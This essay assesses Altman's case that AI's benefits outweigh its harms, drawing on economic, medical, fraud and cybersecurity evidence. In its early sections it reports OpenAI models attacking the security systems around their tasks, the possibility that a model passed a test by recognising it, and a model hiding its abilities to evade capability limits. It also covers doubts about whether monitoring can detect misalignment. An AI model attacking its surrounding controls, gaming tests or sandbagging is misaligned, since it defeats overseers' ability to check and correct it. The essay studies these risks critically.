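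OpenAI admitted in August that it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models could use tools. It extended the monitoring, temporarily paused some training, isolated risky work from the internet and began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. It also tested its existing product safeguards against the July events and concluded that they would have prevented the breach.

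OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait, to see whether a model would attack those systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

This is good evidence for Altman's view that developers can learn from limited harm. Within about six weeks of disclosing the breach, OpenAI had a new test and a model that passed it. But Astra may have passed either because it is no longer inclined to attack such systems or because it recognised the test. OpenAI's own scale puts the ability to recognise a test, at least when prompted, in the lowest tier for loss of control. Later in September, other OpenAI agents behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, so whatever the company had learned had not made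 all its models behave as expected.

These break-ins were closer to near misses than to small catastrophes. Pilots report thousands of near misses every year, and flying is safer because they do. But a near miss helps only if people treat it as a warning. Space shuttle engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before a seal failure destroyed Challenger. Because the earlier crews had come home safely, managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk.

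### Whether a developer can tell

Altman's bargain works only if someone can recognise a catastrophic risk before the catastrophe happens. The best outside evidence on this is METR's review, published on 20 October, of a claim in an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

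The reason for the low risk matters as much as the estimate. If Anthropic's models were safe in July mostly because they could not do enough damage, that safety will decline as the models improve, even if nothing else gets worse. Altman's word "bounded" would then describe the limits of one generation of models. By November both companies reportedly had much stronger unreleased models, so a judgment about July may not have held for long.

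METR's doubt about detection is more damaging. If 10 of 100 models were dangerous, and a test passed 90% of the safe ones but also 60% of the dangerous ones, 81 safe models and 6 dangerous ones would pass. About 7% of the passing models would be dangerous, hardly better than the original 10%. If the test passed only 5% of the dangerous models, that figure would drop below 1%. Most models would pass either test, but a pass on the second would be much stronger evidence of safety. METR could not be confident that Anthropic had the second kind of test.

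After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, METR came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have been too optimistic, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders see what the company sees. In Anthropic's favour, it showed METR the examples, and METR was free to publish an unflattering review.

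METR was reviewing Anthropic, so its findings don't automatically apply to OpenAI, but there is some reason to think OpenAI has a similar problem. Astra behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, but Patience (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's own documentation records a real decline in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning for misalignment.

For now, developers can probably distinguish most individual harms, such as a cloned voice used to cheat a pensioner, from catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. They can also measure many dangerous abilities fairly well, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking. They are much less able to tell whether a model with those abilities will stay under control, which determines whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face remains a limited hack.

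If the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, the most direct way to keep it low is to limit capability. Altman and Brockman moved towards this on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they wrote that there was reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such a limit would depend on measuring what a model can do, though not on judging its motives, and a model that hid its abilities during testing could evade the limit. As a precaution, OpenAI's framework already suggests assuming that such a model is as capable as the evidence allows.

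## Whether the benefits outweigh the harms

If society can set catastrophes aside, the rest of Altman's case depends on whether ordinary good outweighs ordinary harm. In the Politico excerpt reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026), he says people "will do" orders of magnitude more good than bad. Nobody can refute that prediction yet, but researchers have measured some of the benefits and harms since 2025, and their results give some idea of how likely he is to be right.

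### What would count as evidence

If Altman was counting uses of AI, he is almost certainly right that the good outweighs the bad. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of the American users surveyed looked up information with AI and 54% wrote with it, and very few of them can have been criminals. But such a count gives a recipe the same weight as a working cyberattack. It also doesn't show how little some people do with AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes the use of AI at work as widespread but shallow.

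A better test would compare the value of the benefits with the severity of the harms, and count only what AI added. Someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT could have found one with a search engine a minute later, so the benefit of AI is the minute saved. Similarly, a criminal who clones a voice might have made the phone call anyway and fooled fewer people, so the harm from AI would be the additional people fooled.

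The comparison should also count benefits and harms over the same years. Thubron complained that AI's concrete benefits were hard to list, that most were in science and many were small, and that the cure for cancer might arrive later. Altman can count a cure he expects in 2032, but then he also has to count that year's hacks and scams.

### What people say AI is worth to them

The largest measured benefit of AI comes from asking people how much money they would want for going without it. Brynjolfsson and Collis's team asked about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and about 1,900 in March 2026. Each person saw one of seven sums between $1 and $500, chosen at random, and said whether they would give up every AI tool like ChatGPT for a month in exchange.

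From the share who refused each sum, the economists calculated that the average user would have wanted $98 a month in 2025 and $124.50 a month in 2026. For 115 million users, the 2026 figure comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the latest growth came from new users.

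This money is consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay. Consumers worldwide were expected to spend only about $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025, so the public seems to be keeping most of the gain. This partly answers Marcus's charge that the public suffers so that Altman can get rich.

The survey also measures what AI adds beyond existing tools quite well, because a person deciding whether to take $50 to give up AI will remember that search engines still exist. However, the offer was hypothetical, and people often respond differently to real ones.

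The average also depends heavily on a few people. The median user wanted only $11.48 a month, while 12% of users refused even $500. The economists capped every answer at $500, so those 12% contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. The total is much too low if they would have wanted at least $5,000, but too high if some of them refused just because they disliked the question.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is "not a full welfare analysis", since it leaves out effects on anyone other than the user. If a scammer had answered honestly, the study would have counted AI's value to them as a benefit without subtracting the harm to their victims.

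### Productivity, medicine and science

Evidence from workplaces is more mixed. In a METR trial in the first half of 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower. METR began a larger trial that August but judged the results unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who refused were probably the ones AI helps most, so the trial probably understated the gain from AI.

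In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records of 300 million events in programmers' work, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. AI assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, the delay shifted from writing code to reviewing it. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

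Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had only a small effect on American productivity so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) gives a more hopeful example. Since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector, which includes software publishing, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed, but timing alone can't separate its effect from those of other changes at software companies.

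Forecasters disagree about how much AI will raise productivity, even when they use the same method. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024 that put different assumptions into the same formula. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected about 0.7 percentage points every year. Over a decade, the second forecast is about ten times the first, before subtracting any harms.

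In medicine, some of the best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening that enrolled about 106,000 women. In results published in 2025, radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than radiologists working in the usual way, and had 44% fewer readings to do. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, but this is a real benefit compared with screening without AI.

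Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a sign that AI is speeding up scientific research. The value of faster research is very hard to measure.

Altman's claim to Politico was about what people will do when AI is widely available, and neither example quite supports it. The Swedish hospitals used a specialised program for reading scans, and OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with a system it had not released. The women in the trial would have benefited just as much if the public had never had access to ChatGPT. Both examples are still good reasons to develop AI and use it in hospitals and laboratories.

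### Fraud, mental health and jobs

Fraud is the easiest harm to count. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first with a section on AI, which recorded 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives total reported losses of $20.877 billion from just over a million complaints. The AI complaints accounted for about 4% of total losses and averaged about $40,000 each, roughly twice the overall average.

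iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI said its AI figures could be too low. Victims can't mention AI if they never noticed it, and many people don't report fraud at all. But some of these criminals would have stolen the money without AI, so $893 million could also overstate the losses AI added, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The effect of chatbots on people's mental health is much harder to determine. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal plans or intentions. With some 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people. The number is alarming, but it doesn't measure how many of these people were in trouble because of ChatGPT.

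Experiments have found signs of both benefit and harm. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, with 210 adults. After four weeks, users with depression had improved considerably more than similar people on a waiting list. The same year, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it most each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

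Neither trial could have detected a rare but severe harm. If a chatbot comforted a thousand people and contributed to one suicide, a trial with a few hundred participants would probably record the comfort but not the suicide. The evidence on the worst outcomes is mostly individual cases and lawsuits, and it is rarely clear in these what would have happened without the chatbot.

Studies of AI's effect on jobs seem to contradict each other. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after accounting for other changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it.

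Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined government household survey data for June to August 2026. They found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. Adding people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change the result.

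Both studies could be right. If AI keeps a graduate from getting a programming job and they become a sales assistant instead, they lose part of a career and are missing from the payroll figures for programmers, but they don't count as unemployed.

Effects on jobs are also hard to add up, because the same decision can count as both a benefit and a harm. If a firm produces the same software with three junior programmers instead of four, an economist would record a benefit because productivity has risen by a third, while the fourth programmer would record a harm.

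### How far the numbers go

The 2025 dollar figures favour Altman. American users gained about $116 billion from AI and reported losing $893 million to AI-related fraud, a ratio of 130 to 1, or slightly more than two orders of magnitude. If AI had played a part in all the fraud reported to the FBI, the ratio would have been about 6 to 1.

The larger ratio looks sensitive to even a small number of deaths. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that value, 27 additional deaths in 2025 would have pushed the ratio below 100 to 1, and about 11,500 would have canceled the benefit altogether. Nobody knows whether chatbots caused 27 more deaths than they prevented that year, or prevented 27 more than they caused.

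The sum also leaves out AI's value to businesses and hospitals, which would improve the ratio, and its harm to people looking for their first job, which would worsen it. Much of what people care about has no accepted price. Economists can put a dollar value on a month of ChatGPT because people can imagine giving it up for money, but there is no similar way to compare the benefit of solving a problem in fluid dynamics with the harm of a teenager's loneliness.

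The evidence makes it quite likely that AI now does Americans more ordinary good than ordinary harm. It does not establish that the good is 100 times greater, and there is much less evidence for other countries.

### Why the ratio does not settle regulation

A safeguard is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefits it removes, even if the good is 100 times the harm overall. That ratio would be a strong reason not to abolish chatbots, which the bills before Congress would not do.

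Based on the American figures, a safeguard that prevented half of the AI-related fraud would save about $446 million a year, or about 32 cents a month for each of the 115 million users. If users value their time at $20 an hour, 32 cents is worth about a minute. By this rough comparison, a check that took every user more than a minute a month would cost more than it saved.

This supports Altman's dislike of blunt restrictions. But the result depends almost entirely on how well the check is targeted. If it applied only to the most suspicious 0.1% of accounts and worked equally well, it could take each of those users 16 hours a month before the costs exceeded the savings.

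The zero-harm trade that Altman refused is rarely practical. Credit-card companies could end card fraud by cancelling every card. Instead, they block suspicious payments, which inconveniences a few honest customers, and accept the fraud that remains. Preventing the last scam is usually far more expensive than preventing the first, so a sensible regulator stops well before eliminating them all.

Altman could answer that many small safeguards add up to exclusion. Fifty rules that each remove 0.2% of the benefits would together remove nearly 10%, far more than all the harm they were meant to prevent. Each rule might still have looked worthwhile to its proposers if they compared the loss from that rule alone with all of the original harm.

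The remedy is to judge each new rule by how much of the remaining harm it removes. If the total harm is 1, and each rule halves what remains but imposes a burden of 0.2, the first rule removes 0.5 and the second removes 0.25, so both are worth having. The third removes only 0.125, so it is not. The combined burden of the rules that pass this test can never exceed 1, because each rule's burden is smaller than the harm it removes, and there was only 1 to remove.

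Altman's answer has some force because, in practice, different states and agencies write their own rules, and none is responsible for the combined burden. A nurse might put up with an identity check, a waiting period or a long form, but give up on AI when faced with all three. Regulators would probably never hear about that, but they would hear about a scam. Still, this is a better argument for a single set of rules than for weak ones.

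### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The discussion so far leaves out catastrophe, as Altman does. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth.

His simplest model assumes that AI raises consumption per person at a rate g of 10% a year, and that each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption grows from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). Society chooses the T that maximizes expected welfare, which is proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c). The term u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, a person gets each year from consuming c, and being dead counts as zero.

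Another year of AI brings extra consumption of g, but also a chance δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. He writes it as v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. In the United States a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. It pays to continue as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, and the best time to stop is when

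v(c*) = g/δ.

If the risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. That value, v, rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than 5 years of consumption, so society should not start using AI. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

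The result also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. When γ is 2, the value falls to a quarter, and when γ is 3, to an eighth.

If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year and γ is 1, v rises so slowly that society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be 33%. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2%.

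In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking in three cases.

| Value of an extra dollar when consumption doubles | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
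| A quarter (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| An eighth (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth hardly raises the tolerable risk when γ is 2 or 3, because the good that more consumption can do anyone is limited. A lower death rate, by contrast, offsets the risk of extinction directly, because surviving a disease and surviving AI are both ways of staying alive.

Musk and Amodei have given estimates of doom between 10% and 25%. When γ is 2 or 3, all of these risks are too high to accept for growth alone, but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Demographers have estimated that curing every cancer would add only about three years, so AI's medical benefits would have to go far beyond a cure for cancer to justify risks this high.

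Growth of 10% a year may also be too optimistic. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call it extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, although they expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly. They think 4% to 5% is more reasonable. At 5% growth and a risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 5, so under Jones's simple model, using AI would not be worth the risk even at the start. It would be worth it only if the yearly risk were below about 0.8%.

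Altman told the UN that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. The model rarely implies so strict a limit. If AI brings infinite wealth but not longer lives, the tolerable risk falls towards zero as society gives future generations nearly as much weight as the present one. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the tolerable risk above 90%, because future people would live longer too. Few people would accept that conclusion, which suggests that the model leaves something out. Jones points out that, in the model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree.

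The model also assumes that society must either accept the risk or forgo AI, although Jones notes that waiting might be better if safety work could reduce the danger first. In his 2025 paper, he assumes that AI will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer, which is the marginal question again, applied to extinction. The share of national income to spend is roughly the product of the percentage fall in risk for each 1% increase in spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01, 1% and 180, that share is 1.8%.

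In most of the scenarios he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk was worthwhile, even if people cared nothing for future generations. For the United States, that would be nearly $300 billion a year. The exceptions were mainly cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

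## Whether wide access makes society safer

Altman argues that people will do far more good than harm with AI, and that a society can protect itself better if everyone has access to it. Cybersecurity is the best test of the second claim, because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software, and several organisations count the flaws people find, repair and exploit.

### How access helps both sides

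A company that makes hospital software can use a strong model to find and repair flaws in its own programs before a criminal finds them. If thousands of companies do this, they will check obscure software that no large laboratory would have thought to check. Wide use also reveals problems with a model early, because customers try things that the developer's testers didn't. It also spreads power. If a single company had the only model that could break into well-protected systems, everybody else would depend on that company's honesty and security.

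But criminals get the model too, and their job is easier. They need only one working flaw, while defenders have to repair them all. Criminals can also attack within an hour of finding a flaw, but defenders must write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and get every user to install it.

Suppose a security firm finds a flaw today, the developers need 70 days to repair it, and hospitals need another 30 to install the repair. If criminals would find the same flaw on day 120, the hospitals have 20 days to spare. Now suppose everyone has a better model, and criminals find the flaw on day 40 instead. If the repair and installation still take 100 days, the hospitals are exposed for 60 days. If the model also cuts the repair to 20 days and the installation to 10, the hospitals stay safe, but with only 10 days to spare.

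So it matters which steps AI speeds up. It has clearly sped up finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% this year. Installing fixes is much harder to speed up, because a hospital can't restart the computers in an operating theatre whenever a fix comes out. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong.

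The AI companies expected attackers and defenders to be closely matched. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In the same letter, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

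### Twice as many flaws, and few of them exploited

Publicly reported software flaws usually receive a number in a shared catalogue, the CVE list. The security firm VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries by early November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the total had passed 100,000 by the middle of the month, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

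Attackers have used few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identified 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation between January and June, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14. Clubic's November article also put the overall share near 1.4%.

The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit is a poor measure of danger. If the number of recorded flaws doubles while the exploited share falls from 1.9% to 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws still rises by almost half. The share would also fall if researchers used AI to record thousands of trivial flaws that criminals had no use for. It is more reassuring that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, which VulnCheck found was in line with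 2024 and 2025.

The evidence on whether attackers are getting faster is mixed. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But the proportion of exploited flaws that were first exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Attackers seem to have become faster at exploiting published flaws, but no better at exploiting flaws before they are published.

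VulnCheck can count only the exploitation that somebody notices. It also counts flaws instead of victims, so a flaw in a little-used plug-in adds as much to the total as a flaw in most of the world's websites. The figures also can't show whether wide access is the reason exploitation did not surge. During the same months, defenders got much better models and the companies kept the most dangerous abilities from the general public, and either could explain it.

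### The backlog in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners used Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own code. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and keeps a public record of what it finds.

On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks the ledger had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Patrick Garrity, who tracks the project for VulnCheck, thought this looked like "a staggering failure".

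Maintainers, the people who look after the software, had fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic passed on to them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counts 217 fixed and 4,866 still unfixed. At 15 fixes every eight weeks, the rest would take roughly 50 years. This comparison is fairer to Anthropic than dividing 217 by all 37,966 findings, because most of those are candidates that nobody has checked. In October Anthropic wrote that its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

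That forecast isn't credible, because the ledger probably lags well behind the repairs. Garrity himself has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and software projects usually publish an entry once a repair is ready. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The ledger therefore can't be used to measure how much safer Glasswing has made anyone.

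The evidence is much better on what holds up the work of finding and fixing bugs. Anthropic says its limit is the number of people who can check findings. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* cites experts who consider repair the real bottleneck. In October Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them. Garrity objects that this leaves maintainers to do the checking. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

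If ten times as many people could find software flaws, maintainers would have a longer queue of reports, some of them false, but could not write ten times as many repairs. A criminal can discard many bad leads if one works. So the next increase in AI models' ability to find flaws will probably help attackers more than defenders, unless the same models also write and test repairs that maintainers can trust.

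### The PHP emergency in October

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 that looked worrying, but nobody could exploit them, so the project left them alone. According to Pearlman (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in early August 2026 to turn such bugs into a working attack, now known as PHP2Shell, that could seize control of a server.

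About ten weeks of secret repair work followed. Pearlman describes a fix that changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus had delayed one repair for months. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers appeared on forums, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The project released its repairs the next day, earlier than planned, and The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) told everyone who ran PHP to update immediately.

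Many people expected a disaster. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites and that banks in Japan went offline. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Four days later, the confirmed successful attacks were on decoy servers, including 35 on machines that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

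By the end of the month, one security firm had seen at least six successful attacks, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese group that started with about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them to 240 targets and broke into 24. Most of those break-ins came on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the repair. Two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

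OpenAI says in *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. That seems right, and it is a good example of access revealing a problem early. An outside firm with a strong model showed that experts had been wrong to call these bugs harmless. But people must have dismissed many other bugs as too hard to exploit, and attackers can also use AI to revisit them.

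The defenders' lead was also small. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patch and three before the leak on the forums, so somebody had either heard about the flaw or worked it out. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project had to patch seven more critical flaws in November, one of them because its October fix was incomplete.

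Mass attacks may have failed because people updated quickly, or because the flaws were so hard to exploit that attackers had to tailor their code to each kind of server. In the second case, the outcome was partly luck, and the next flaw might be easier to exploit. The episode also doesn't settle whether the response was excessive, since taking a site offline for a day tends to look unnecessary when it has prevented an attack.

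### Three ways of restricting a model

No leading American developer offers its strongest hacking abilities to everyone. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Todd reports that Anthropic had already combined Glasswing and another programme for vetted users into three tiers of access for cybersecurity work.

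OpenAI does much the same with Astra, at first limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers of either company therefore get a model that can do more than the company lets them do with it. Either company can also change its mind about a customer at any time.

A developer that publishes its weights can't do that, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tried to deal with this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The weights became public on 4 November, according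 to Sebastian Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, so the public version kept about five-sixths of the gain. That isn't surprising, because much of hacking is understanding code and working through long problems, and the company could not remove those skills without ruining the model for ordinary programmers. The loss also affects defenders who use the model to test their own systems, and an attacker with a collection of hacking manuals could train some of the missing knowledge back in. Removing the material was still worth trying, but a test score doesn't measure how many attacks the removal will prevent.

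Attackers already combine tools from several companies. Dream found signs that the group behind the firewall break-ins had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and used two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reported on 4 December that American officials believed intruders had used an AI framework called ARTEX against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic can delay such groups by keeping the best abilities from them, but can't deprive them of AI tools altogether.

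### The cryptography findings

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two new attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was choosing new methods that can withstand quantum computers and public attacks would show which ones to trust.

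Five months later the companies did the opposite and restricted access to security findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, but would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

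They had good reason to treat the two cases differently. Cryptographers can drop a proposed method before anyone depends on it, but replacing one that protects banks, hospitals and phones takes years, and an attacker who knew the weakness could exploit it meanwhile. OpenAI and Anthropic hope to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, which they describe as several years earlier than planned. The move will not protect old messages, because someone who recorded encrypted traffic in 2026 can keep it until they can read it.

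The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new standards meant to replace the weak methods. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the findings. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes the National Security Agency (NSA) confirming that the discoveries "impact the security" of some systems in current use. The NSA also urged everyone to move to the new standards.

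Secrecy will work only for a while. If two companies separately found such weaknesses within a few months, a third will probably find some too, and the companies point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research. They announced no pause in their statement, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

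### One laboratory or everyone

When Altman rejected the single-lab arrangement in October, Wheatley understood him to be objecting to any gatekeeper who withholds AI's benefits. Two months later, Altman's company and another in San Francisco knew things about the internet's encryption that they would not tell the public.

He was probably right to agree to that. But it means the choice he described, between one laboratory and everyone, has little to do with what either company does. Both let the public use their models for almost everything and keep a few abilities for people they have approved. The remaining questions are how many people they approve, who approves them and when a restriction ends.

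How long a restriction should last depends on the flaw. A flaw in PHP becomes much less dangerous once most servers have the repair, which takes weeks or months, so a restriction on discussing it can be short. For cryptography, the restriction may have to last for years. A company cannot wait until every server is repaired, because many run old versions of PHP that their owners may never update. Altman's argument is useful here as a presumption that restrictions should end unless the company can explain why they should continue.

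Opponents of gatekeepers have a strong case even if the companies mean well. In November, more than 30,000 of the findings in Anthropic's ledger were not public. Many will turn out to be false or trivial, but a private company still holds a long list of possible ways into other people's software, and a thief who copied it would have a head start on everyone else. Anthropic also decides whom to protect first while selling to many of the same organisations. Nothing in the record shows that it has favoured its customers, though outsiders would find it hard to tell.

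Protection is unequal as well. The roughly 50 partners with access in April could search their code before anyone outside the group had the same tool. Some of the benefit spreads, since everyone who uses Windows is safer when Microsoft repairs it. But it does not reach a clinic whose appointment system came from a small local firm outside the group. Even PHP, which most of the web relies on, had too few specialists to do the repairs.

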